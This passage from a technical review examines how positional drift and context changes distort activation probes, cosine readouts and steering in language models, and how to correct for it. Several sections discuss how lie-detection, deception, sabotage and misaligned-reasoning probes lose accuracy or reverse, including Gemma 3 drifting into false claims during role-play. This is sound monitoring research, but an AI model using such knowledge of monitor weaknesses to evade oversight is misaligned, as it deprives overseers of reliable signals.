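The kind of text changed the rate much more than the longer context did. This is weak evidence against a large drift over the first few hundred tokens, at least for this probe. However, the measurement pools all positions in each kind of text, and 600 tokens is short by current standards.

How a positional offset affects a probe's output depends on how the probe combines token scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares several methods, including the average score, the highest score, the last token's score and the highest average over a sliding window. If the offset leaves scores unchanged in the first half of a text and adds 1.5 to each score in the second, the average rises by 0.75 and the last token's score by 1.5, and the highest score will more often come from the second half.

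The scoring method should also match how the probe was fitted. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), directions fitted at the last token had a lower AUROC when the researchers scored every token and kept the highest score. The researchers note that the mean activation and the noise can differ at earlier tokens. The maximum also picks up the largest random score in the text, so some of the drop could come from the number of tokens scored. Kramár and colleagues found that even probes that replace the maximum with a learned weighted average raised too many alarms on very long inputs.

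### A padding control in Gemma 2

An experiment by Aleksandrov, Bashirov and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism*, shows that extra context alone can change activations enough to affect a probe. They studied ways of adapting Gemma 2 2B to a task without changing its weights. The task was to label online comments with any of five categories, such as insult or threat. They compared the original instruction with three adapted versions:

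- GEPA, an automatic method, rewrites the instruction as a much longer text.
- Prompt tuning adds learned vectors before the model's input.
- Prefix tuning adds learned keys and values to every attention layer.

They also tested a padding prompt of matched length, which added context without helping with the task. For each of 1,000 comments, they recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and subtracted the activation under the original instruction. If $\delta_i$ is this change for comment $i$ and $\bar\delta$ is the average change, the share common to all comments is

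$$\eta = \frac{\|\bar\delta\|^2}{\frac1N\sum_i\|\delta_i\|^2} .$$

The table gives this share at two layers. It also shows the cosine similarity between the original and changed activations at layer 18, before and after subtracting the average activation in each condition.

| Change | Shared part, layer 6 | Shared part, layer 18 | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
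| Padding | 95% | 48% | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| GEPA | 96% | 64% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Prompt tuning | 97% | 57% | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Prefix tuning | 98% | 68% | 0.50 | 0.16 |

At layer 6, padding moved almost all activations by the same vector $\bar\delta$, so it would add roughly the same amount, $w\cdot\bar\delta$, to every score of a typical probe. At layer 18, about half of the squared change differed from comment to comment. That part can add noise or weaken the signal, and a new threshold can't fix either problem. These proportions are for the whole activation, though, and could be quite different along a particular probe's direction.

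A large shared change does not have to come from position. Prefix tuning adds no tokens to the residual stream, yet its change had the largest shared part at both layers.

Aleksandrov and colleagues then trained linear probes to predict the five labels, using 8,000 comments with the original instruction. They measured performance with an F1 score, which is calculated from the predicted and true labels for each comment, then averaged, and has a maximum of 1. The probes scored 0.77 to 0.83 with the original instruction but only 0.16 to 0.73 with the adapted ones. New probes trained in each adapted context scored 0.74 to 0.80, so a linear probe could still extract the information. Padding reduced the original probes' accuracy in a similar way, but the paper gives no separate figure for it.

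This result is consistent with a positional offset but doesn't prove that one caused the loss. The F1 score depends on a threshold, so an offset would lower it even if the probe still ranked every comment correctly. Padding also made the model itself worse at the task, so its activations may have distinguished the labels less clearly. Refitting only the constant $b$ on padded inputs would show how much of the loss comes from a shared shift in the scores. Reporting AUROC would show whether the ranking also changed.

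Two other experiments suggest that ranking can stay accurate when text is added. *Rift* (2026) tested a lie detector based on how many directions a prompt's activations spread over. In 20 pairs of geography prompts, those that asked the model to lie were longer. Padding the honest prompts to the same length raised their average score from 0.160 to 0.179, about a quarter of the way to the lying prompts' 0.238. The AUROC was 100% with and without padding. This measure depends on length by design and is not a linear probe, but the result is what one would expect from an offset smaller than the gap between the groups.

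*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) used linear probes to detect when a model gives the wrong answer about a list of word pairs in its prompt. Random tokens separated the list from the question. When the amount of random text matched the probes' training data, the probe-based detector's AUROC was on average 12.0 percentage points higher than that of the model's own confidence across six models. With a different amount, the advantage fell to 8.6 points and shrank in five of the six models, although a change in the model's confidence could also have affected the comparison. The experiment did not test the detector at a fixed threshold.

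### Factuality scores that flip in a conversation

The reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found in Gemma 3 is easy to mistake for positional drift. They trained their factuality probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. They then replayed prewritten conversations to the 27-billion-parameter version and tested the probe at different points. In one conversation the model discusses its own consciousness, and in another it makes claims about chakras and eventually describes itself as a god.

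At each point, Lampinen and colleagues added a yes-or-no question and scored the activation at the answer token twice, once for "Yes" and once for "No." If $\phi$ is the probe's score, $a_i^+$ the factual answer to question $q_i$ and $a_i^-$ the non-factual one, their margin is

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i,a_i^+) - \phi(q_i,a_i^-)\right] .$$

A positive margin means factual answers score higher. The margin became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation but stayed roughly the same for general questions.

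None of the positional changes in the earlier example can produce this reversal. An offset common to both answers cancels in the subtraction, and so does the constant $b$. Making all activations longer or shorter changes the size of the margin but not its sign. A weaker signal moves the margin toward zero but not past it. Noise makes the margin less certain but doesn't systematically reverse it.

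Position could still affect "Yes" and "No" differently, but Lampinen and colleagues balanced the questions so that each answer was correct equally often. If a late position raised the score of every "Yes" by 3, the margin would rise by 3 for questions where "Yes" is correct and fall by 3 for the others, so the total would stay the same. Position alone also would not explain why the margin reverses for questions about chakras but not for questions about sound.

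The model's answers changed in a similar way. After the chakra conversation, its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to 0%, while its accuracy on general factual questions fell only from 99% to 95%. After the conversation about consciousness, accuracy on that topic fell from 86.4% to 36.4%.

Other results point to the role that the model is playing:

- In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, the margin moved back and forth as the model took each side. Position only increases during a conversation, so a steady drift would not alternate like this.
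- When the chakra conversation ended with the model criticizing its earlier answers, the margin partly recovered, although the text had become longer.
- Science fiction stories about similar topics changed the margin much less.
- When a user declared "opposite day" and the model gave two false answers as examples, a simpler version of the probe reversed within three exchanges. The text was still very short.

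Plotting the factual and non-factual scores separately shows a shared shift. Over the conversation about consciousness, all answers began to score as somewhat less factual, in addition to the reversal. This bias cancels in the margin but would affect classification with a fixed threshold. It could come from position, the conversation's content or both, and a padding control would help separate the two causes.

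*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage and deception, uses the same kind of subtraction to remove context-specific bias. The study subtracts the probe's score for the answer "No" from its score for "Yes."

The reversal also doesn't mean the model has lost information about what is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) makes this point about probes trained only on contexts where a model answers truthfully. In those contexts, the correct answer is also the one the model intends to give, so a probe may learn to detect either. If the model later lies, a probe that learned to detect the model's intended answer will score below chance, even if another direction still identifies the truth. Lampinen and colleagues reduced this risk by including "opposite day" examples in their main probe's training data, but the probe still reversed in the two conversations.

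In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a standard truth probe did only slightly better than chance when a model played a character with false beliefs, which is further evidence that roles can affect probes. Results improved markedly when the probe scored the token that ends the model's turn instead of the last token of the statement. The choice of token can therefore affect a probe's results even within a single reply, for reasons unrelated to the token's distance from the start of the text.

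### Probe performance at each position

A direct test for drift would be to plot the scores of one fixed probe at every position, separately for texts with and without the concept. No one seems to have published such a plot for a large model on long, ordinary texts, but related measurements exist for much smaller models and much shorter sequences.

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer models on sequences of nested brackets. One probe estimated how many brackets were open at each point, and its estimates had a correlation of about 0.40 to 0.45 with the true number along the whole sequence, with no trend. Another probe identified the bracket that had to close next. It was almost 100% accurate until the end of the sequence, where accuracy fell to 97.1%. These results suggest that the signal remained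 about equally clear, but a correlation calculated at each position can't reveal an offset shared by all the estimates at that position.

Sharma and colleagues also trained the first kind of probe on sequences of up to 64 tokens and tested it on sequences of at least 128. The correlation was 0.18, compared with 0.67 in the ordinary test, and the share of variance explained ($R^2$) fell from 0.44 to −2.20, which is much worse than always guessing the average. The estimates were therefore badly off in level or scale. They also carried much less signal, because with a correlation of 0.18, even the best shift and rescaling would raise $R^2$ to only 0.03.

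The number of open brackets varied more in the long sequences, so position was confounded with bracket count in this test. The published errors imply that the variance in the number of open brackets was about 1.1 in the ordinary test and 7.1 in the long sequences. The long sequences therefore contained bracket counts that were rare in the probe's training data, which could explain much of the failure.

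*Ulterior Motives* (2026) gives a clearer example of a signal that fades. The paper studied a model that reasons through a series of vectors before it writes an answer, and used linear probes to distinguish inputs that primed the model for misaligned reasoning from ordinary inputs. Between the first and sixth vectors, misses rose from 113 to 437 out of 1,000, while false positives fell only from 94 to 83.

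If both groups' scores were normally distributed with equal spread and had dropped by the same amount, false positives would have fallen to about 9 as misses rose to 437. Still assuming normal distributions with equal spread, the actual figures mean that the gap between the groups shrank from about 2.5 standard deviations to 1.5. The researchers concluded that the activations for primed inputs became more like those for ordinary inputs as the reasoning continued. Lowering the threshold would catch more primed inputs but also flag more ordinary ones.

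## How a positional shift biases cosine similarity with a concept direction

A positional offset adds the same amount to a linear probe's score for every activation at a given position. Cosine similarity also divides by the activation's norm, which the offset changes. Cosine scores can therefore change with position even if the offset is orthogonal to the concept direction.

### The readout with an offset

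Let $w$ be a concept direction of norm 1, $h$ the activation that a text would have without the offset, and $o$ the offset. The readout is

$$\cos(w, h+o) = \frac{w\cdot h + w\cdot o}{\sqrt{\|h\|^2+\|o\|^2+2\,h\cdot o}} .$$

The offset adds its own projection, $w\cdot o$, to the numerator. It also adds its squared norm and a cross term under the square root in the denominator. The cross term is zero if the offset is orthogonal to the content.

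Suppose an activation has a component of 3 along $w$ and an orthogonal component of norm 10. Its cosine with $w$ is $3/\sqrt{109}$, or 0.29. Adding a positional offset of norm 10 that is orthogonal to both components lowers the cosine to $3/\sqrt{209}$, or 0.21, although the component along $w$ is still 3. If the offset instead has a cosine of 0.1 with $w$, it adds 1 to the numerator, and the cosine is $4/\sqrt{215}$, or 0.27.

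This recovery is misleading because the offset also raises the scores of texts without the concept. Suppose the component along $w$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 3 in texts with the concept and 0 in texts without it. All texts have other content of norm 10, and the threshold is 0.148, the cosine for a component of 1.5.

| Offset at the late position | Typical score with the concept | Typical score without it | Misses | False positives |
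|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Norm 10, at right angles to $w$ | 0.21 | 0 | 19% | 1.7% |
| Norm 10, cosine 0.1 with $w$ | 0.27 | 0.07 | 3.0% | 13% |
| Norm 10, cosine −0.1 with $w$ | 0.14 | −0.07 | 55% | 0.1% |

AUROC is 98.3% in every row because the score still rises with the concept component, but this relationship is guaranteed only if all texts have the same amount of other content. Suppose text A has a concept component of 3 and other content of norm 10, while text B has a concept component of 1 and other content of norm 3. Without an offset, B scores slightly higher (0.32 to 0.29). With an offset of norm 10 at right angles to everything else, A scores about twice as high (0.21 to 0.10). An offset can therefore reorder texts at the same position under a cosine readout, which it can't do under a linear probe.

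An offset of norm 10 is large for this example. An offset of norm 2 at right angles to $w$ would lower the score only from 0.287 to 0.282, while one of the same norm with a cosine of 0.3 to $w$ would raise it to 0.33. When offsets are small, their alignment with the concept direction therefore matters more than their effect on the norm. A cosine of 0.3 is plausible, since the directions of positional offsets and text content overlapped by 0.19 to 0.32 in Llama 2.

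### Similarity between tokens

Researchers also use cosine similarity to compare activations with each other. If two contents of norm $c$ have a cosine of $\rho$, and both tokens share an offset of norm $s$ at right angles to the contents, the similarity is

$$\frac{\rho c^2+s^2}{c^2+s^2} .$$

Two unrelated content vectors of norm 10 that share an offset of norm 10 therefore have a cosine of 0.5 instead of 0. For related content vectors with a cosine of 0.6, the offset raises the cosine to 0.8. This halves the gap between related and unrelated pairs, from 0.6 to 0.3.

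A nearest-neighbor search, which looks for the stored activations most similar to a query, can still work if all tokens share the same offset. It is less reliable when tokens from different positions have different offsets. Suppose the query comes from a late position with an offset of norm 10, and the stored tokens include an unrelated one from a similar position and a related one from an early position with no offset. The unrelated token has a cosine of 0.5 with the query, while the related token has a cosine of only 0.42, even though its content has a cosine of 0.6 with the query's content. The search would rank the unrelated token first unless the content cosine exceeded 0.71. Neighboring tokens in the same text are also more similar to each other because their attention heads average over almost the same earlier tokens.

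### Comparing concept vectors

The same problem affects concept vectors. If a researcher simply averages activations over texts with a concept, the result includes whatever all texts have in common. Vectors for two unrelated concepts can then look similar because both were measured at position 500, and vectors for the same concept can look different if one was measured at position 10 and the other at position 500.

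An informal experiment with GPT-2 XL shows how strong the component that activations share can be. The experimenter averaged activations over fantasy, science fiction and sports stories and checked which vocabulary tokens each average promoted most. The top seven were the same for all three genres and included "enormous" and "massive." After the experimenter subtracted the average activation over general text, the fantasy vector promoted words such as "Elven" and "enchantment," and the science fiction vector promoted "interstellar" and "asteroid."

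This subtraction is called *mean-centering*. *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) uses it to extract steering directions for concepts with no obvious opposite to subtract. Mean-centering improved results for GPT-J at the best layer, but not at every layer.

Subtracting one global mean leaves the positional offset in place. Subtracting the mean activation of texts without the concept, taken at the same positions, removes both the global mean and the offset, but the offset can return if the two sets of texts differ in length. Suppose the texts with the concept are longer and each activation comes from the last token. If the true concept difference has norm 3 and the difference between the positional means has norm 4 and is orthogonal to it, the extracted vector has a cosine of only 0.6 with the true direction. The vectors extracted for two unrelated concepts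 with the same imbalance would have a cosine of 0.64 with each other.

Xenos and colleagues created a similar imbalance in topic instead of length by drawing about 90% of the examples from one cluster of topics. They then subtracted the average over all concepts. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and their steering score was 46% lower than with balanced data. Mean-centering therefore does not remove a confounder that differs between the concept's examples and the rest.

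### Anisotropy

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured *anisotropy*, the tendency of activations to point in similar directions, as the average cosine similarity between the activations of randomly chosen words. In GPT-2, this average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. If the activations have similar norms, an average of 0.6 means that their shared mean accounts for about 60% of their average squared norm.

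Ethayarajh corrected other similarity scores by subtracting this average. The correction removes the shared increase but not the compression. In the earlier example, it lowers the related pair's cosine similarity from 0.8 to 0.3, whereas subtracting the offset from the activations before taking the cosine gives the correct value of 0.6.

Anisotropy alone doesn't show that activations depend on position, because a vector that is the same at every position would also produce it without making a readout drift. To link anisotropy to position, we need to know what the shared component contains.

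### A few dominant coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split each cosine into the contributions of individual coordinates, $u_i v_i/(\|u\|\,\|v\|)$. They used Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens and found that a few coordinates produced most of the average cosine similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of it. In one layer of XLNet, another language model, a single coordinate accounted for more than 99%.

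These coordinates also determined which pairs looked similar. After the researchers removed the top three from GPT-2's last layer, the recomputed similarities explained only 23% of the variance in the original ones. Yet setting the dominant coordinates to zero barely changed the predictions of GPT-2 or XLNet. Cosine similarity can therefore depend mostly on coordinates that have little effect on the model's output.

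Some of these coordinates responded strongly to the first position or to periods. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, pairs of first-position tokens had an average cosine similarity above 0.99. Pairs of tokens at other positions averaged 0.62, so the first token can't explain most of the anisotropy.

A dominant coordinate acts like a large offset in a concept readout. In the example with a component of 3 along $w$ and other content of norm 10, suppose a dominant coordinate has a value of 30. If $w$ has no weight on that coordinate, the cosine falls from 0.29 to 0.09. A weight of 0.1 would add 3 to the numerator, as much as the concept itself contributes. A small positional change in such a coordinate could therefore affect the cosine more than a large relative change elsewhere.

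### Outliers from position embeddings

*Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) traced similar coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa to position embeddings. In BERT, coordinate 557 had the lowest value in 96.6% of activation vectors and was also an outlier in the embedding for the first position. In RoBERTa, coordinate 588 had the highest value in every activation vector and in 99.8% of position embeddings from the fourth onward.

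The researchers then trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without position embeddings, and the outliers appeared only in the model with them. This supports a positional origin, but removing the embeddings also left RoBERTa unable to use word order, since it has no causal mask. Its perplexity was 354 without the embeddings, compared with 4.3 with them.

The outlier coordinates had similar values in almost all activations, so they belong mainly to the global mean and don't necessarily track position, even if their origin is positional. Luo and colleagues found that these coordinates contributed most to a linear classifier that predicted position. But the classifier had no constant term, and a large coordinate with a nearly fixed value could have served as one.

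Setting the outliers to zero made both models' activations nearly isotropic, with an average cosine close to zero between random pairs. On a standard test of sentence similarity, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.59 to 0.63 for BERT and from 0.57 to 0.61 for RoBERTa. The scores of linear classifiers trained on the activations changed by at most half a percentage point on three tasks. A trained classifier can give an irrelevant coordinate little weight, but cosine similarity includes that coordinate in the activation's norm whatever its weight in $w$.

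### What later research confirmed and disputed

A large shared mean also occurs in a recent architecture with RoPE. In *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training*, Cao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and examined the activations entering an MLP in a deep layer. Almost every token had a positive cosine with the mean, and the mean had a cosine of about 0.99 with the activations' strongest direction. The size of the mean relative to the typical activation norm generally grew during training. But these measurements pool all positions, so they can't show whether the mean is the same at every position or changes with position.

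Researchers disagree about whether anisotropy is unavoidable. In *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) found it in models that process data other than text, and in language models where word frequency should not directly cause it during training. In a later version, *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024), they linked it to sharp attention patterns, but acknowledged that the evidence was correlational and came partly from untrained layers. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, however, Machina and Mercer (2024) found that the large Pythia models are isotropic.

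Results can also depend on the definition. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) defines anisotropy as the share of the total squared norm along the activations' strongest direction. Let $M$ be the squared norm of the first token, $R$ the total for all other tokens, and $\alpha$ the share of $R$ along the first token's direction. The anisotropy is then at least

$$\frac{M+\alpha R}{M+R} .$$

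In the earlier example of a first token with norm 14 and 99 others with norm 1, this is at least 66%, even if all the tokens are at right angles to each other and their average cosine is zero. The first token alone can therefore make a model highly anisotropic by this measure even when it is isotropic by average cosine.

It is also unclear how much anisotropy matters. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) notes that some earlier conclusions depend on fragile measures, and that models may benefit from concentrating activations along a few directions. Even if a shared mean is useful to the model, it can still distort cosine similarity with a concept direction.

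### Dot product, cosine and centered cosine

Each readout responds to different kinds of drift. In the table, "shrinks" means the score moves toward zero, and each offset is at right angles to the rest of the content.

| Change at a late position | Dot product | Cosine | Cosine after subtracting a fixed mean | Cosine after subtracting the mean at that position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation gets longer | Grows | No change | Changes slightly | No change |
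| Offset along $w$ | Shifts | Shifts | Shifts | No change |
| Offset at right angles to $w$ | No change | Shrinks | Shrinks | No change |
| More unrelated content | No change | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |

*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) uses angles to detect harmful prompts because they separate an activation's direction from its norm, which grows with depth. This argument for cosine similarity holds if every component of the vector grows by the same factor, as in the first row. If the norm grows because of an offset or unrelated content, dividing by the norm creates an error that the dot product doesn't have.

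*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) provides an example from a model's unembedding vectors, which turn the final activation into a score for each vocabulary token. These vectors had an average cosine of 0.52 with their mean. After the researchers scaled each vector to unit length, the vectors' dot products with a fixed direction were almost uncorrelated with the original values. When the researchers subtracted the mean before scaling, the two sets of values remained strongly correlated. Unembedding vectors have no position, but the geometry is the same for activations that share a positional shift.

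Subtracting a fixed mean can also cause a small error. Suppose the mean has norm 10 and the rest of the activation has norm 10, with a component of 3 along $w$. The centered cosine is 0.30. If the whole activation doubles, subtracting the old mean leaves one copy of the mean behind, and the cosine falls to 0.27.

Subtracting the mean activation at the same position avoids this error, but the resulting cosine is unreliable when the activation is close to that mean. A BOS token has the same activation in every text, so the subtraction leaves a zero vector and the cosine is undefined.

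Mean-centering can greatly change cosine similarities. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) clustered activations from a small Pythia model and compared the cluster averages. The average cosine between them fell from 0.36 to 0.002 after centering. They note that methods for finding concept directions can look consistent across training runs just because their directions all stay close to the same mean.

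A lower average cosine isn't necessarily a better measure of meaning. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) compared distances between demographic groups in Mistral-7B's activations with differences in their survey answers. Centering raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30 but lowered the correlation within each of the three types of group, such as combinations of age and political party. The overall gain came from differences in scale between types. Pooling short and long texts could produce a similar false improvement.

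Centering also leaves the variance of each coordinate unchanged. In Timkey and van Schijndel's experiments, centering improved agreement with human judgments of word similarity in most models, but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant coordinates varied too much. Dividing each centered coordinate by its standard deviation worked better than centering alone.

Brzozowski and Chung object that this treats the coordinate axes as special, when they consider those axes arbitrary in the residual stream. The dominant coordinates suggest that the axes are not entirely arbitrary, and the gain in a normalization layer also acts on each coordinate separately. Still, the extra step changes the angles between activations and concept directions, so it does more than remove an offset.

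### Steering strength and the norm

The norm also affects steering. Adding a steering vector of length $a$ at right angles to an activation $x$ turns the activation by an angle of $\arctan(a/\|x\|)$, so the same vector can have a weaker effect at positions where the norm is larger. A vector of length 5 turns an activation of norm 10 by 27 degrees, one of norm 20 by 14 degrees, and a first-token activation of norm 140 by only 2 degrees.

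Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that, in a simplified model, most tokens' probabilities rise to a peak and then fall as steering strength increases. The strength at which they peak depends on the context, so a strength that works well on one text can be too weak or too strong on another.

Scaling the edit to each token's norm, as Xenos and colleagues do, keeps the angle between the original and edited activations the same at every position. This angle is 27 degrees for an edit at right angles to the activation and half as long. The scaling is a good correction if the whole activation has become longer, but it can overcorrect if the extra length comes from an offset. With content of norm 10 and an offset of norm 10 at right angles to it, the activation has norm 14.1 and the edit has length 7.1. The edit is then 71% as long as the content,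 compared with 50% without the offset. An edit with a fixed length of 5 would still be 50% as long as the content, even after normalization, which would shrink both by the same factor.

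## Controls and corrections for position

A readout can change on long inputs because of position, because of the added text, or because it combines scores from more tokens. Controlled tests can separate these causes and show which correction is worth trying.

### Testing a readout for position bias

The test needs a few hundred short passages of similar length, half with the concept and half without.

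1. Place every passage at several positions, such as after 0, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 tokens of neutral text, and score the same tokens of the passage each time.
2. Plot the average score and its spread at each position, separately for passages with and without the concept.
3. Try to predict the position from the score alone.
4. Repeat everything with different kinds of filler.
5. Put the filler after the passage instead of before it.

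Using the same passages at every position reduces noise and rules out differences between passages as an explanation for changes with position. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 across passages, and a passage's scores at two positions correlate at 0.9. With 100 passages, the average change between the two positions has a standard error of 0.045, compared with 0.14 if each position had its own 100 passages.

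When the two groups of passages are plotted separately, an offset moves both averages by the same amount, while a weaker signal brings them closer together relative to the spread. A new threshold can correct only the offset. A single plot of all passages could stay flat even as the two groups converge.

Predicting position from a linear probe's score catches changes that a straight trend line misses, such as a rise followed by a fall. If late scores are 1.5 standard deviations higher than early ones, the best predictor can tell early from late scores 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The predictor should be nonlinear, because the spread of scores can change while their average stays the same. It should also receive only the score, because the position information that Haviv and colleagues recovered from whole activations may lie in directions orthogonal to the probe's own, which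 the probe ignores.

Different fillers are necessary because the filler's content can also affect the activations. Moving a passage in a RoPE model requires filler, because attention depends on position only through the distances between tokens, and adding 10,000 to every position number leaves those distances unchanged. Researchers can test GPT-2 without filler, because it has a learned embedding for each position and they can start numbering at 500.

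No filler is fully neutral. The padding that Aleksandrov and colleagues used made the model worse at its task. *Rift* padded prompts with repeated "Note:" tokens, which are themselves unusual text. *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects* (2025) reports that even the special padding tokens that software uses to bring texts to equal length changed activations and the quality of replies in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models.

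Repeating one passage doesn't solve the problem either. When Huber and colleagues repeated the same block 64 times, activations at the end of later copies differed from those in the first copy, especially in later layers. The differences did not grow steadily with distance. The researchers attribute them to RoPE, but with RoPE a copy processed alone would produce the same activations at any position. The later copies probably differed because they attended to the earlier ones, which therefore acted as content.

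Encyclopedia articles, computer code and random tokens are useful fillers because they have little in common. If the scores shift by a similar amount with all three, the cause is probably position or the amount of preceding text. These two normally increase together, so a correction based on position can work for either. If the shift changes sign between fillers, their content matters more than position or length.

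Placing the filler after the passage tests for effects of pooling, the step that combines token scores into one score for the text. The causal mask prevents the passage's tokens from attending to later ones, so their scores can't change. If the score for the whole text still changes, the cause is pooling. Averaging dilutes the passage's scores with those of the filler, and taking the maximum makes a false positive more likely as filler is added.

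### Subtracting the positional mean

The simplest correction subtracts the positional offset $p_t$ from each activation:

$$x'_t = x_t - p_t .$$

Subtracting the mean activation $p_t$ at position $t$ lowers a linear probe's score by $w\cdot p_t$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. Correcting the probe therefore requires only the average score at each position, not the whole mean vector. With 400 texts, the standard error of that average is 5% of the scores' standard deviation. Correcting a cosine readout requires the whole mean vector because subtracting it also changes the activation's norm.

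Subtracting each position's exact mean activation leaves every position with the same mean, so no linear function of the activation correlates with position. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar check on image models, which process an image as a grid of patches. A linear classifier could recover a patch's location from the original activations, but did no better than chance on activations without their positional part. A nonlinear classifier might still succeed if the variance depends on position.

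The correction needs an estimate for every position where the readout will be used. For 128,000 positions and 4,096 coordinates, that is about 524 million numbers per layer, and few documents are long enough to provide data for the last positions. If the offsets change gradually, a smooth curve needs much less data:

$$\hat p_t = \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k\,(t-\tfrac12)}{T}\right).$$

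Here $T$ is the number of measured positions and each $c_k$ is a fitted vector. With $K=10$, the curve has only 40,960 parameters per layer. Song and Zhong (2023) found that ten low frequencies accounted for 99.7% of the pattern of dot products between GPT-2's offsets, in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. For BERT on computer code, a similar measure was only 70%. The offsets often change too abruptly over the first few tokens for a smooth curve to fit, so those positions need separate estimates.

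A fitted curve is unreliable at positions past the measured range. Beyond $T$, the cosines repeat the curve in reverse, so the estimate at position $T+1{,}000$ is almost the same as at $T-1{,}000$. Using the last estimate for all later positions would also fail if the mean continued to change, as it did in Llama-3-8B past the trained context length. Extending the context length also changes the means at earlier positions, so one has to measure them again.

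The offsets may also depend on the kind of text. Song and Zhong found smooth offsets of similar rank when they ran GPT-2 on code and BLOOM on random tokens. But offsets can be similar in rank and smoothness and still be different vectors, so offsets estimated on web pages might not correct a probe used on code.

Subtracting positional offsets can also remove part of the concept. Suppose the concept raises a score by 4 and appears in half of late text but no early text. The average late score is then 2 higher even without positional drift, and subtracting the difference would lower every late score by 2. Estimating the offsets only from texts without the concept avoids this.

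### Standardizing by position

Standardizing corrects the spread of the scores as well as their average. If $m_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the average and standard deviation of the score $s_t$ on texts without the concept, the standardized score is

$$z_t = \frac{s_t-m_t}{\sigma_t} .$$

It takes about 200 texts per position to estimate the standard deviation to within about 5%. Grouping neighboring positions reduces the total.

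Standardizing keeps the false-positive rate steady but can't undo an increase in noise. Suppose the concept raises the score by 4 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 at early positions and 2 at late ones. With a threshold of $z=2$, the false-positive rate is 2.3% at both, but the miss rate rises from 2.3% at early positions to 50% at late ones.

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) studies individual MLP neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained mainly on code. It standardizes each neuron's activation within 20 groups, one for each combination of four token types and five equal parts of the prompt. Changing the groups changed which neurons responded most to a programming construct, and token type mattered more than position. Grouping by position alone can therefore confound the effects of token type and position.

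Standardizing readings separately for each fifth of the prompt also created some of the apparent effect of length. Wilam placed padding before eight kinds of Python statement whose readings seemed sensitive to length. In 54% to 98% of cases, the padding moved the statement into a later fifth, so the method standardized its readings with different values. Using the original fifth's values instead reduced the share of neurons that seemed length-sensitive by a median of 41%.

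In a causal model, it is better to correct drift using a token's position counted from the start of the text than its relative position. The 500th token has the same activation whether the text ends at 600 tokens or 3,000, but it falls in the last fifth of the shorter text and the first fifth of the longer one. Wilam's prompts had a median length of only 55 tokens, so grouping by relative position had the practical advantage of giving each group enough data.

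### Projecting out the positional subspace

Another option is to remove every direction along which the positional mean changes. If the columns of $U$ are orthonormal directions that span the positional subspace and $\mu$ is the global mean, the corrected activation is

$$x' = x - UU^\top(x-\mu) .$$

Projecting out the subspace that contains the positional offsets removes only about ten directions if the offsets are as low-rank as in GPT-2 and Llama 2. It also works at unmeasured positions if the offsets there stay in the same subspace, but they may not do so past the trained context length.

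Projection also removes content that lies along the positional directions. Let $r^2=\|U^\top w\|^2$ be the share of the concept direction $w$'s squared length that lies in the positional subspace. If the concept changes activations only along $w$ and noise is equally strong in all directions, projection multiplies the separation between the two groups, measured in standard deviations, by $\sqrt{1-r^2}$.

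If $w$ has a cosine of 0.05 with each of ten positional directions, $r^2$ is 0.025 and the separation falls by 1.3%. If each cosine is 0.3, $r^2$ is 0.9 and the separation falls by 68%. A cosine of 0.05 is about the average overlap in GPT-2, and 0.3 is near the top of the range in Llama 2, so projection probably reduces the separation less in GPT-2. But these figures compare individual vectors, and the overlap could be quite different for a particular concept, so it's better to calculate $r^2$ for the probe itself.

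*LEACE* (2023) is an alternative that removes the information a linear classifier could use while accounting for correlations between coordinates, so it changes the activations less. For either method, a good control is to delete a random subspace of the same size, as the LEACE researchers did. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) shows the need for this control, since on one model the researchers could not distinguish the effect of any two-direction deletion from that of a random deletion.

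### Setting thresholds by position

Instead of changing the activation, one can choose a separate threshold $\tau_t$ for each range of positions so that

$$P(s_t>\tau_t \mid \text{no concept}) = \alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the desired false-positive rate. This requires many texts without the concept, because few of them score near the threshold. For a target rate of 1%, a threshold set on 1,000 texts gives an actual rate with a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. With 10,000 texts, the error is 0.1.

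For a linear probe, subtraction and standardization are equivalent to particular choices of $\tau_t$. None of these corrections changes the ranking of two texts scored at the same position, so they can't recover a lost signal. They can still improve a ranking that mixes texts scored at early and late positions.

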